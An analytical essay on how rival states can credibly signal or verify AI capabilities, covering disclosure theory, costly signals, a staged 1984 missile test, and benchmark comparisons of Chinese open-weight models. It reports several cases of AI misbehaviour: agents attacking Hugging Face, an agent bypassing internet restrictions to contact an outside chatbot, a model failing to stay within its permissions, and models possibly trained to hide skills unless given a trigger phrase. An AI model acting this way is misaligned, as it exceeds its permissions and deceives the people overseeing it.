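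Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same excess of honesty among Taiwanese subjects. Senders also conveyed more than the theory allows when Cai and Wang made the sender's own information wrong up to 10% of the time, much as a government may be misinformed about its own companies' models. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, had teams make the decisions. They found that the great majority of strategic truth-telling was consistent with the best reply to the players' beliefs about each other, which suggests that it came more from calculation than from a preference for honesty.

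Governments may be less honest than these students. Average earnings in Cai and Wang's sessions ranged from about $10 to $32, so a sender could gain very little by lying. A government can also have specialists study what its rival will believe, and it can keep records of earlier exchanges. Experience may also make people less open. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning over 31 rounds, but they cite an earlier experiment by Blume and colleagues in which subjects played 60 rounds, met the same opponents about ten times and saw summaries of past play. Senders in that experiment learned to reveal less, and receivers became less gullible.

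Receivers in government also lack information that the students had. Cai and Wang's students knew the exact size and direction of the bias and learned the secret number after every round. An American analyst reading a Chinese report on an unreleased model would have to guess the bias and might never learn the true score. Without a record comparing past reports with the true results, the analyst could not work out how much to discount the report, and might do worse by partly believing it than by ignoring it.

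## Why strength can be demonstrated and weakness cannot

An analyst who cannot tell how much to discount a rival's claims may do better to ask for evidence. In economics, verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that the sender could have withheld but could not have faked. A government that only says its model can find unknown flaws in software is engaging in cheap talk. The rival's experts don't have to rely on that claim if the government lets them pick a program and watch the model find a flaw in it.

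### How silence comes to mean weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sender who holds such evidence can end up revealing everything, even if it would rather keep quiet. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* are both about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

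Suppose a state's best model is at one of five capability levels, from 1 to 5, and its rival considers each equally likely. The state can prove its level without giving anything up, and it wants the rival's estimate to be as high as possible. If the state stayed silent at every level, the rival would estimate 3, the average. But a state at level 5 can raise that estimate by showing its evidence. Once the rival expects this, silence rules out level 5 and the estimate for a silent state falls, which gives the state a reason to disclose at level 4 too.

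| Levels at which the state is silent | Rival's estimate if it hears nothing | Next level to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 only | 1 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. A rational rival works through the steps in advance and reads silence as level 1 from the start.

### What success and failure prove

An army doctor who sees a recruit lift 80 kilograms knows that the recruit can lift at least that much. A recruit who fails may be weak or may want to avoid military service. Most tests of ability work only because the person taking them wants to pass.

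A demonstration can set a lower bound on an AI model's capability but not an upper one. If the model solves a hard task in front of a rival state's experts, it has at least the capability that the task requires. If it fails, the experts learn little, because the state demonstrating it could have produced the same failure by using a weaker version of the model, a poorer setup or less computing time.

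Suppose the rival thinks it equally likely that a state's model is strong or weak. In an honest attempt, a strong model solves a certain task 90% of the time, and a weak one never does. One success therefore proves that the model is strong. After a failure, the rival should put the chance that the model is strong at 9% if it is sure that the attempt was honest. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a state with a strong model would make it fail on purpose, it should put that chance at 35%. If it is sure that such a state would do so, the failure should leave its estimate at 50%.

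The lower bound is not certain, because a model can score well by luck. If a model solves 18 of 20 tasks that the rival picked at random from a large collection, the rival can be fairly confident that the model would solve at least 72% of the whole collection, because a model with a lower success rate would do that well less than 5% of the time. The rival also has to see every attempt, or the state could show only the successful ones.

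A demonstration proves only the capability that the rival saw. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach orbit, but not that its factories were mass-producing missiles. Likewise, a model that breaks into one network in a demonstration may be too slow or expensive to use against a thousand.

Developers do sometimes try to establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities by testing for a basic skill that any dangerous model would need. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic has used some hacking challenges this way, reasoning that a model without these skills is unlikely to carry out attacks on its own or give experts much help. Such tests stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 3.7 had become too capable for one of the biology tests it used this way.

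This method can work for a developer that tries hard to make its model succeed, but a state that wants to look weak can let its model fail the basic test as well. Even an honest tester may not try hard enough, as when Meta first reported low scores for its model on hacking tasks. According to the same essay, Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous hacking skills, but its tests had not established this.

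### Why a demand for proof works in only one direction

A rival can answer an overstatement by asking for proof. If Beijing said that a Chinese model could find serious flaws in a widely used operating system, Washington could name the system and ask to see a flaw. A bluffing government would have to refuse or fail. A demonstration sets only a lower bound, but a state that wants to look strong will show the most it can. If it proves that it has reached at least level 4 and stops there, the rival can infer that it is at level 4.

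A rival cannot expose an understatement by asking for a demonstration. If Beijing said that its best model could not find such flaws, Washington could watch the model fail repeatedly without learning whether the statement was true. If Washington had the model itself and could test it without limits, it would learn much more about that model, but not whether a stronger one existed.

Suppose the state in the five-level example now wants the rival's estimate to be as low as possible. Unravelling could begin only if a state at level 1 proved that it was no higher, which it cannot do. A state at level 5 could prove its level but does not want to. The state therefore stays silent at every level, and the rival's estimate remains 3, which is two levels too high for the weakest state and two levels too low for the strongest.

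An honest state that really is weak is at a disadvantage because it cannot prove its weakness. If Chinese developers were far behind and Beijing wanted to calm American fears, poor test results would not help, because Beijing would show the same results if it were hiding a stronger model. The rival is also worse off, because such results give it no warning of a very strong model. If weak states want to exaggerate their capabilities and strong states want to understate them, neither has evidence that it is both able and willing to show.

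### Why a strong state may still stay silent

Unravelling can fail even when a state wants to look strong. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye gave one reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Investors may not know whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so managers with bad news can hide among those with none. A government may likewise have no evidence to show because its developers have not finished testing a model or have not told officials what it can do.

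If the rival in the five-level example thinks there is a 50% chance that the state has no evidence, unravelling stops early. A state with evidence discloses it at levels 3, 4 and 5 but stays silent at levels 1 and 2, and the rival who hears nothing estimates the level at about 2.6. If the chance is only 10%, a state with evidence stays silent only at level 1, and the rival's estimate after silence falls to 1.7. A government that wants to keep the option of staying silent therefore benefits from a reputation for being poorly informed about its own companies. A rival can make having no evidence a weaker excuse by asking for a particular test on a particular date, which gives the state time to produce the evidence.

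Disclosure may also harm a state more than it helps. To prove that a model can break into well-defended systems, the state may have to use up a software flaw that it was saving for espionage. The rival also learns that the feat is possible, which may persuade it to fund the same research. If the disclosure includes detailed records of the model's work, the rival could use them to train its own model. Suppose these losses are as bad for the state as a fall of 1.6 levels in the rival's estimate. If all states were silent at first, a state at level 5 would still disclose. The rival's estimate of a silent state would then be 2.5, so a state at level 4 would gain only 1.5 levels by disclosing and would keep quiet.

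A state can credibly cite secrecy when it refuses to prove a capability, so a rival learns more by asking for a demonstration that would reveal few secrets. For example, if a model can prove hard mathematical theorems, the rival can check a proof without seeing the model. Offensive hacking is much harder to demonstrate without revealing secrets.

The argument also assumes that the receiver draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory with a game much like the five-level example. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the truth, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

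In theory, senders will reveal every number above 1, and receivers will guess 1 when a sender stays silent. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they seem to have stayed silent because it was profitable.

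Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever they hear nothing. Senders whose number is 1 or 2 then do better by staying silent. Their numbers average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is a full point too high. Receivers could correct it if they learned the true number after each round, but a government rarely finds out what a silent rival was hiding.

Governments have experts, so they may be less trusting than laboratory subjects, but they cannot be as sure of what the other side wants. In the experiment, everyone knew that senders wanted high guesses. Americans who suspect China of running a secret AI programme take Chinese silence as a sign of strength, while those who think Beijing would gladly show off a powerful model take it as a sign of weakness. A rival can reliably infer weakness from silence only if it is sure that the silent state wants to appear strong.

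### Staged demonstrations and the 1984 missile test

All this assumes that the state cannot fake the evidence, but critics once accused the United States of faking a demonstration to deceive the Soviet Union. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army tried to destroy a missile warhead in flight by ramming it with an interceptor that used an infrared sensor to find the target by its heat. The first three tests, all in 1983, failed, but the Army announced that the fourth, in June 1984, had succeeded. The announced success helped President Reagan's new Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles.

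Nine years later, four former Reagan officials told the New York Times that the programme had rigged the fourth test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, they claimed that the wider deception had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars countering the American system, and that false information had also reached Congress. The Independent reported an allegation that both missiles had secretly carried radio beacons to make sure they met.

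Senator David Pryor asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to look into the matter. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet views of American missile defences. European Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) explained that the target carried explosives that would destroy it even if the interceptor missed. But the early misses were too wide for an explosion to fool anyone. According to GAO, the plan covered the first two tests, and the department dropped it before the third.

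GAO rejected the main allegations about the fourth test. It found that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target, and that the interceptor had followed its own sensor, not a beacon. It also found that the department had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, which GAO considered reasonable because nobody knew how well the sensor would work. The department had not told Congress about this change or the deception plan. European Stars and Stripes reported that Pryor remained convinced the change was part of a pattern of deception.

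GAO relied on test data and records from a decade earlier, and found that the data on the collision were consistent with the Army's claim. It investigated the deception plan, the collision, the guidance system, the target and the accuracy of official statements, but not how Moscow had reacted, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the claim about Soviet spending.

The deception plan failed because it needed the interceptor to come close. Hidden explosives could have made a slightly inadequate weapon look adequate, but not one that missed by a wide margin. The fourth test was a real success, but the Army had made the target easier to find, so the test set a lower bound on the interceptor's capability only under those conditions. A Soviet observer who did not know about the change could have overestimated how well the interceptor would perform against a real warhead.

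A state could similarly rig an AI demonstration by training the model on the task beforehand, giving it hints or choosing a badly defended network for it to attack. The rival can prevent much of this by bringing its own tasks and keeping them secret until the test begins.

The state might also have human experts secretly do the work, but a time limit makes that harder. If the rival sets 200 tasks that would each take an expert three hours and wants all the answers within an hour, the state would need about 600 experts, even if they could divide the work perfectly. The state might still pass the tasks to another country's model. The rival would then learn that the state had access to that level of capability, but not that the state's own developers had achieved it.

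## Signals that a misreporting state would find too costly

A weak state cannot prove its weakness by failing a test, but it could send what economists call a costly signal, an action that a strong state would find too costly to imitate. In 1973 Michael Spence modelled how workers use education to signal ability that employers cannot observe directly. A strong state can also use a costly signal if it finds one that a weak state would find too costly to fake.

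### The separating condition

Suppose being believed is worth *B* to a state. A signal separates honest states from dishonest ones if it costs an honest state no more than *B* and a dishonest state more than *B*, because only honest states then have a reason to send it.

For example, a government might say that it has no secret frontier programme and offer to accept an enforceable cap on the computing power its developers use to train a model. Being believed is worth 10 units to the government, whether or not its claim is true. Under the cap, a state with no hidden programme would lose 4 units because its developers would have less freedom to grow, while a state with a hidden programme would lose 25 because it would have to give the programme up. An honest state therefore gains 6 overall by accepting, but a dishonest one would lose 15, so it refuses. Neither would accept if being believed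 were worth only 3, and both would if it were worth 30, in which case the rival would learn nothing from acceptance.

The cap must also be checkable. A state that could break it in secret would bear a cost of 4, like an honest state, and keep its programme. If its cost is 25 when the rival catches it and 4 otherwise, its average cost exceeds 10 only if the chance of being caught is above 29%. Monitoring, perhaps through chip records and visits to data centres, would have to catch violations at least that often.

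A dishonest state may also value being believed more than an honest one does, because it has a programme to protect from sabotage. If being believed is worth 10 to the honest state and 30 to the dishonest one, both will accept the cap.

A signal can be useful even if some dishonest states send it. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a hidden programme at 30%. If all honest states and one in five dishonest ones would accept the cap, a state's acceptance should lower that estimate to about 8%.

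In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) points out that a credible signal must be costly for a dishonest sender but need not be for an honest one. For instance, a leader who publicly threatens war and means it never faces the penalty for backing down. Yoder argues that signals of peaceful intent are harder to send because most of them also hurt honest states. A country that cuts its army to reassure one rival is more exposed to all the others. A compute cap has the same drawback, since it would hold a state back against every competitor. If that raised the honest state's cost from 4 to 12, the state would refuse the cap, and its rival might wrongly conclude that it was hiding something.

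### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying upfront for something like mobilising troops, whatever happens afterwards. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. When an honest leader loses nothing by tying their hands, a determined leader makes the strongest commitment available, so a weaker one looks like a bluff.

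In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) distinguished these two types by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions differently gives two more types, installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

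| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later behaviour | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investments in AI models that people can interpret more easily |
| Installment | Later | None | Sustained verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
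| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |

Many real signals combine several types. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they are expensive to build but reduce the damage if war comes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which also reduced the losses he would risk by carrying out his threat.

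Quek tested the four types of costly signal on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the threat more believable only when the cost was 10. Reducible costs made it more believable even when the cost was 2. The experiment measured what people believe about threats, so it doesn't show that bluffing governments avoid these signals, or that the results would be the same for claims about AI.

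Most of CSET's examples signal how a government intends to behave, and would do little to support a claim about capability. A testing centre costs about the same to build whether or not the government is hiding a powerful model. Accounting for chips is more useful, because it would be a much greater burden on a government that was using some of its chips for a secret training run.

### *Demonstrating Restraint*

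In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four types of cost to signals about the intentions of a state that is about to become far more powerful than its rivals. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very advanced AI to threaten their survival. If the United States failed to convince them, those countries might attack before the technology was ready.

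In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive advantage from AI and chooses whether to use it against the rival. A restrained United States gains nothing from doing so. The rival would rather fight early than face an aggressive United States that has this advantage.

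Suppose a war would cost the United States 20, and an aggressive United States would gain 100 by using its advantage. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to 20 for a signal that prevented the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then gain the 100. An aggressive state would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so the rival learns nothing from the signal. The same is true of installment costs.

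A promise that ties a state's hands can still prevent the war by changing what an aggressive state does. If the penalty for breaking the promise were 60, an aggressive United States would make it, wait for its advantage and then break it, for a net gain of 40. If the penalty were 100 or more, it would do at least as well by keeping the promise. The rival could then safely hold back without learning which kind of state it faced.

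Reducible costs must also be high enough to deter a state that would misreport. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

For tied hands or reducible costs to reveal which kind of state the rival faces, an aggressive United States must also fear leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, at least as much as it fears a war. With the same numbers, the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 120. Under these conditions, an aggressive state would prefer an immediate war to making the promise.

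Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties could be large enough to make a signal credible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with overwhelming power would have less to fear from foreign disapproval. A restrained government might also become aggressive or lose office to an aggressive one. A rival that would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 200 from being overpowered would attack despite the signal if it saw more than a 10% chance that one of these changes would happen.

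Most of the near-term measures Patell and Guest propose are milder. These include continuing diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, appointing officials known for restraint, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Patell and Guest think each would probably be inadequate alone but that several together might be enough. They also discuss more speculative ideas, such as weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

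Reassuring the rival may be easier in practice than in the model, which assumes the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. A real government might doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would achieve it or want to use it. The signal would then only have to reduce the rival's fear enough to make war unattractive.

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about intent, not capability. A state could convince its rival that it was peaceful and still misreport its test scores. Capability is in one way easier to signal, because a compute cap is more costly for a state that already has a hidden programme, whereas sunk costs in the paper's model are the same for restrained and aggressive states. But a signal of capability may go out of date sooner, because a state with no strong AI model in January could have one by July.

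A signal of restraint can also accidentally reveal a capability. Patell and Guest warn that if Washington changed its rules for secret weapons programmes to cover AI-derived weapons, its rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming.

### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot take them back, and it gives up some of the income from selling access. Publication also hurts the developer's government, because foreign companies and armed forces can use the model, and the rival can measure what the model does.

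A state can convincingly signal its strength by publishing a strong model, because a state that hasn't built one would have to copy or steal it first.

Publishing a model is a poor signal of weakness. Suppose a government publishes a mediocre model and calls it the best its developers have. An honest state gives away its best model and loses perhaps 8 units of value. A state with a much stronger secret model gives away something it has already surpassed, so it might lose only 3. The separating condition requires the signal to make the dishonest state lose more than the honest one, but here it loses less.

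The signal is also weaker if the developer would have published anyway. Several Chinese companies publish weights to attract users, so a new release from one of them may not reflect a government decision to be open. If Beijing ordered a company to publish a model that the company had planned to sell, Washington would have more reason to treat the release as a signal from the Chinese state.

### Pausing training and withholding a release

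OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are a useful test because they were expensive and the company announced several of them itself. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, until 28 August.

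On 20 September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

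OpenAI, not the US government, lost research time and sales because of these decisions. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Beijing could reasonably conclude that OpenAI took its test results seriously, but it could learn little from the pauses about whether Washington would report such results honestly. OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to foreign governments, since its agents had broken into other organisations' systems and it could not tolerate many more such incidents.

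A dishonest state could fake a pause in training by stopping a public project and continuing a secret one. The rival may also have no evidence of the pause except the developer's announcement, in which case it has to trust that unverified announcement to believe the reported finding. Even a real pause may sacrifice little of a state's lead. If every American developer had stopped for two weeks, the country would have given up about 15% of a three-month lead, or 5% of a nine-month one.

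A shelved release is easier to confirm, because anyone can see that the model is not on sale. But shelving a model doesn't prove that it is powerful. A developer with a disappointing model could also withhold it and call it too dangerous, and would lose less income than a developer with an excellent one.

The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. A bluffing company could also have written a long document, but the partners with access to Mythos made Anthropic's claims more convincing, because they could have contradicted those claims if the model had performed badly.

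### Admitting foreign testers

A state that lets a rival's experts test its models takes a security risk. The visitors may learn how the model works or which software flaws it can exploit, and some of them may be spies. The developer bears much of this risk because its commercial secrets could be exposed. UK AISI already tests American models, but Britain is an ally, and an American company would risk much more by admitting a Chinese team.

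A visit, like any demonstration, can support a state's claim that it has a strong model, but not a claim that it lacks one. Inviting visitors is costly for a state hiding a strong model only if they can look for models they haven't been shown, for example by choosing which sites to enter or questioning staff in private.

Suppose a state has ten large data centres, one of which houses a secret model, and foreign experts may visit three of their choice each year. If they choose at random and would recognise the model when they saw it, they have a 30% chance of finding it in one year and about a 66% chance over three years. A state with no secret model runs no such risk, but it might also refuse the visits to protect trade and military secrets.

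### Legal penalties for false reports

A government could make it a crime for a company to report false test results. An honest company would have to do little more than keep good records. For a dishonest company, the expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a company could gain $50 million by hiding a result that would delay a release, and had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter it.

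A law against falsifying capability findings would mainly help a government know more about its own companies, and so pass on fewer false reports in good faith. It would not deter the government itself from lying, because ministers who had told a company to alter its results would be unlikely to prosecute it for obeying. An independent prosecutor might bring a case, so a rival could trust the law more in a country where courts had punished officials before.

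A state would send a stronger signal by agreeing to be penalized itself for failing to report an incident. Chinese commentators wanted the November talks to consider such a penalty. If it were large and the other side could detect the failure, a government that planned to hide incidents would have a reason to reject it. A government that planned to report honestly would have less to fear, although it might worry that its rival would punish an innocent mistake.

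### Public commitments and the audience at home

A president who promises on television to report every serious AI incident to the rival state loses nothing at the time. Breaking the promise leads to a loss of support only if someone finds out and people whose support the president needs object. Political scientists call that loss an audience cost.

All three conditions are doubtful for a secret finding. If a leader would gain 10 from the lie and lose 50 if exposed, but the chance of exposure is only 10%, the expected loss is 5, so the leader will make the promise and break it. People at home may also approve of deceiving a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for reassuring promises than for threats, or did not appear. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment which found that audience costs can make assurances credible.

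Leaders may avoid binding promises altogether. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that governments preferred flexible commitments even during the Cold War because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. The 2026 talks fit this pattern so far, since the military AI agreement Bessent described is unwritten and therefore easier to abandon.

Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that public commitments can bind autocrats even though voters cannot remove them. She disputes the common objection that such commitments bind autocracies less than democracies, which would imply that Washington should give a Chinese promise less weight than Beijing gives an American one. An autocrat's commitment can be credible if powerful people at home would disapprove of backing down and could act together to punish the leader, and if foreigners can see that this might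 happen. Weeks found that democracies were no better at signalling their resolve than most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions included regimes built around one person, where the leader can stop other members of the elite from organising.

Gibler and Hutchison (2011) also question the evidence for a democratic advantage. Democracies rarely have disputes over territory, which are especially likely to lead to war, so their leaders can choose more carefully when to make public threats. Studies that ignore this may credit democracy with an advantage that comes from having easier disputes.

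*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) concludes that audience costs depend on regime type as well as press freedom, the rules for removing leaders and historical rivalries. However, Quek cites a study of a dozen crises between great powers that found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

These studies do not settle how far a public promise would bind Xi. If Weeks is right, that depends on whether other Chinese leaders could act together against him, which foreigners cannot easily judge. The studies also deal mostly with leaders who back down in open disputes, whereas a false report about a secret model would stay hidden from the public in either country unless someone exposed it.

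A free press makes exposure more likely in the United States, so an American promise may be somewhat more credible. But exposure can still come very late. Former officials made their allegations about the 1984 missile test only after Reagan had left office and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

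## Testing the rival's models independently

If a rival's companies have published a model, a government can download it and test claims about it without relying on a defector or a former official. It can also test a model that a company only serves over the internet, although the company then sees the questions and controls the answers. Neither method needs the rival's cooperation, but both work only on models that developers have chosen to release.

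### What a tester can do with a published model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai's. Z.ai therefore could not see the private test questions or answer them with a weaker model.

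A tester that runs the model itself also has to run it properly. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies, the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks. A tester that wanted the model to look weak could leave out the prompt without saying so, but anyone else with the weights could repeat the test and notice.

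When a state demonstrates its own model, it can make the model fail on purpose. An outside tester that has the weights and fears the model has no such motive, and it can cheaply repeat the test as often as it likes. One long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Repeated failure is therefore fair evidence that the model lacks the skill, though the tester may have missed a better way of prompting it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a developer might train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a particular phrase.

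The United States gains more from testing its rival's models than China does, because many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are not. CAISI tests American models with some safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute could at best test the public versions, which refuse much hacking work, so it would tend to underestimate what the models can do.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

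DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April 2026. The scores in its technical report put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro the same month and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, near OpenAI's older GPT-5. The table gives CAISI's results. Its last column shows GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

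| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
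| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within a point on a fifth. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report included.

To turn the scores into a single figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

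p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, here from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. This lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus about 28. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI then plotted ability against release date to see how long ago American models had reached V4 Pro's level.

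The result depends partly on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. If we apply those weights to the nine scores in the table, the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst make up half of the total. V4 Pro then trails Opus 4.6 by about 8 points, compared with about 5 in a simple average of the nine scores. Another honest tester could have chosen different weights, though CAISI's choice is easy to defend, because a simple average would give a third of the weight to three mathematics tests that every strong model nearly aces.

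Two of the nine tests were private. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles semi-private, meaning that a few outside parties may have seen them. Developers can't train a model on private questions, which is why Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, wants governments to have their own, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (The US government renamed CAISI in the autumn of 2026, and the new initials are CAISSI.)

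Because PortBench is private, Beijing cannot inspect it and has to take CAISI's word for the 44%, much as Washington has to take Beijing's word for a score on an unreleased model. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which would rule out picking the unflattering ones afterwards, but that claim also rests on CAISI's word.

Critics have questioned CAISI's setup and motive. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores differ from the official ones, at 63% rather than about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 79% rather than about 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI averages the tasks differently, and its setup seems to have lowered both American models' scores by about six points, so there is no sign that it favoured them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own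 political agenda". It interprets the report as showing a widening gap, and objects that the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly constant one.

CAISI has an interest in the results of its tests. When it first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the report was "clear that American AI dominates". The announcement also calls CAISI a key element in efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and an agency with that task could be expected to find American models ahead.

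CAISI has also published findings that did not suit that task. Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but its 2026 evaluation found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 93.1 on a mathematics test to GPT-5's 91.8, although it ranked the model behind the American leaders overall. An agency that skewed its measurements to please its minister would probably have left these results out.

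### Why estimates of the gap differ

Other testers found a smaller gap than CAISI's eight months. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, but it tested only hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. Its estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks and covered open-weight models from any country, though most of the leading ones were Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives an estimate from October for hacking alone.

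| Tester | What it compared with older closed models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects tested | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
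| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The American and British institutes agree when they measure the same thing. Both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Most of the apparent disagreement between "eight months" and "four to seven" therefore comes from testing different models and subjects.

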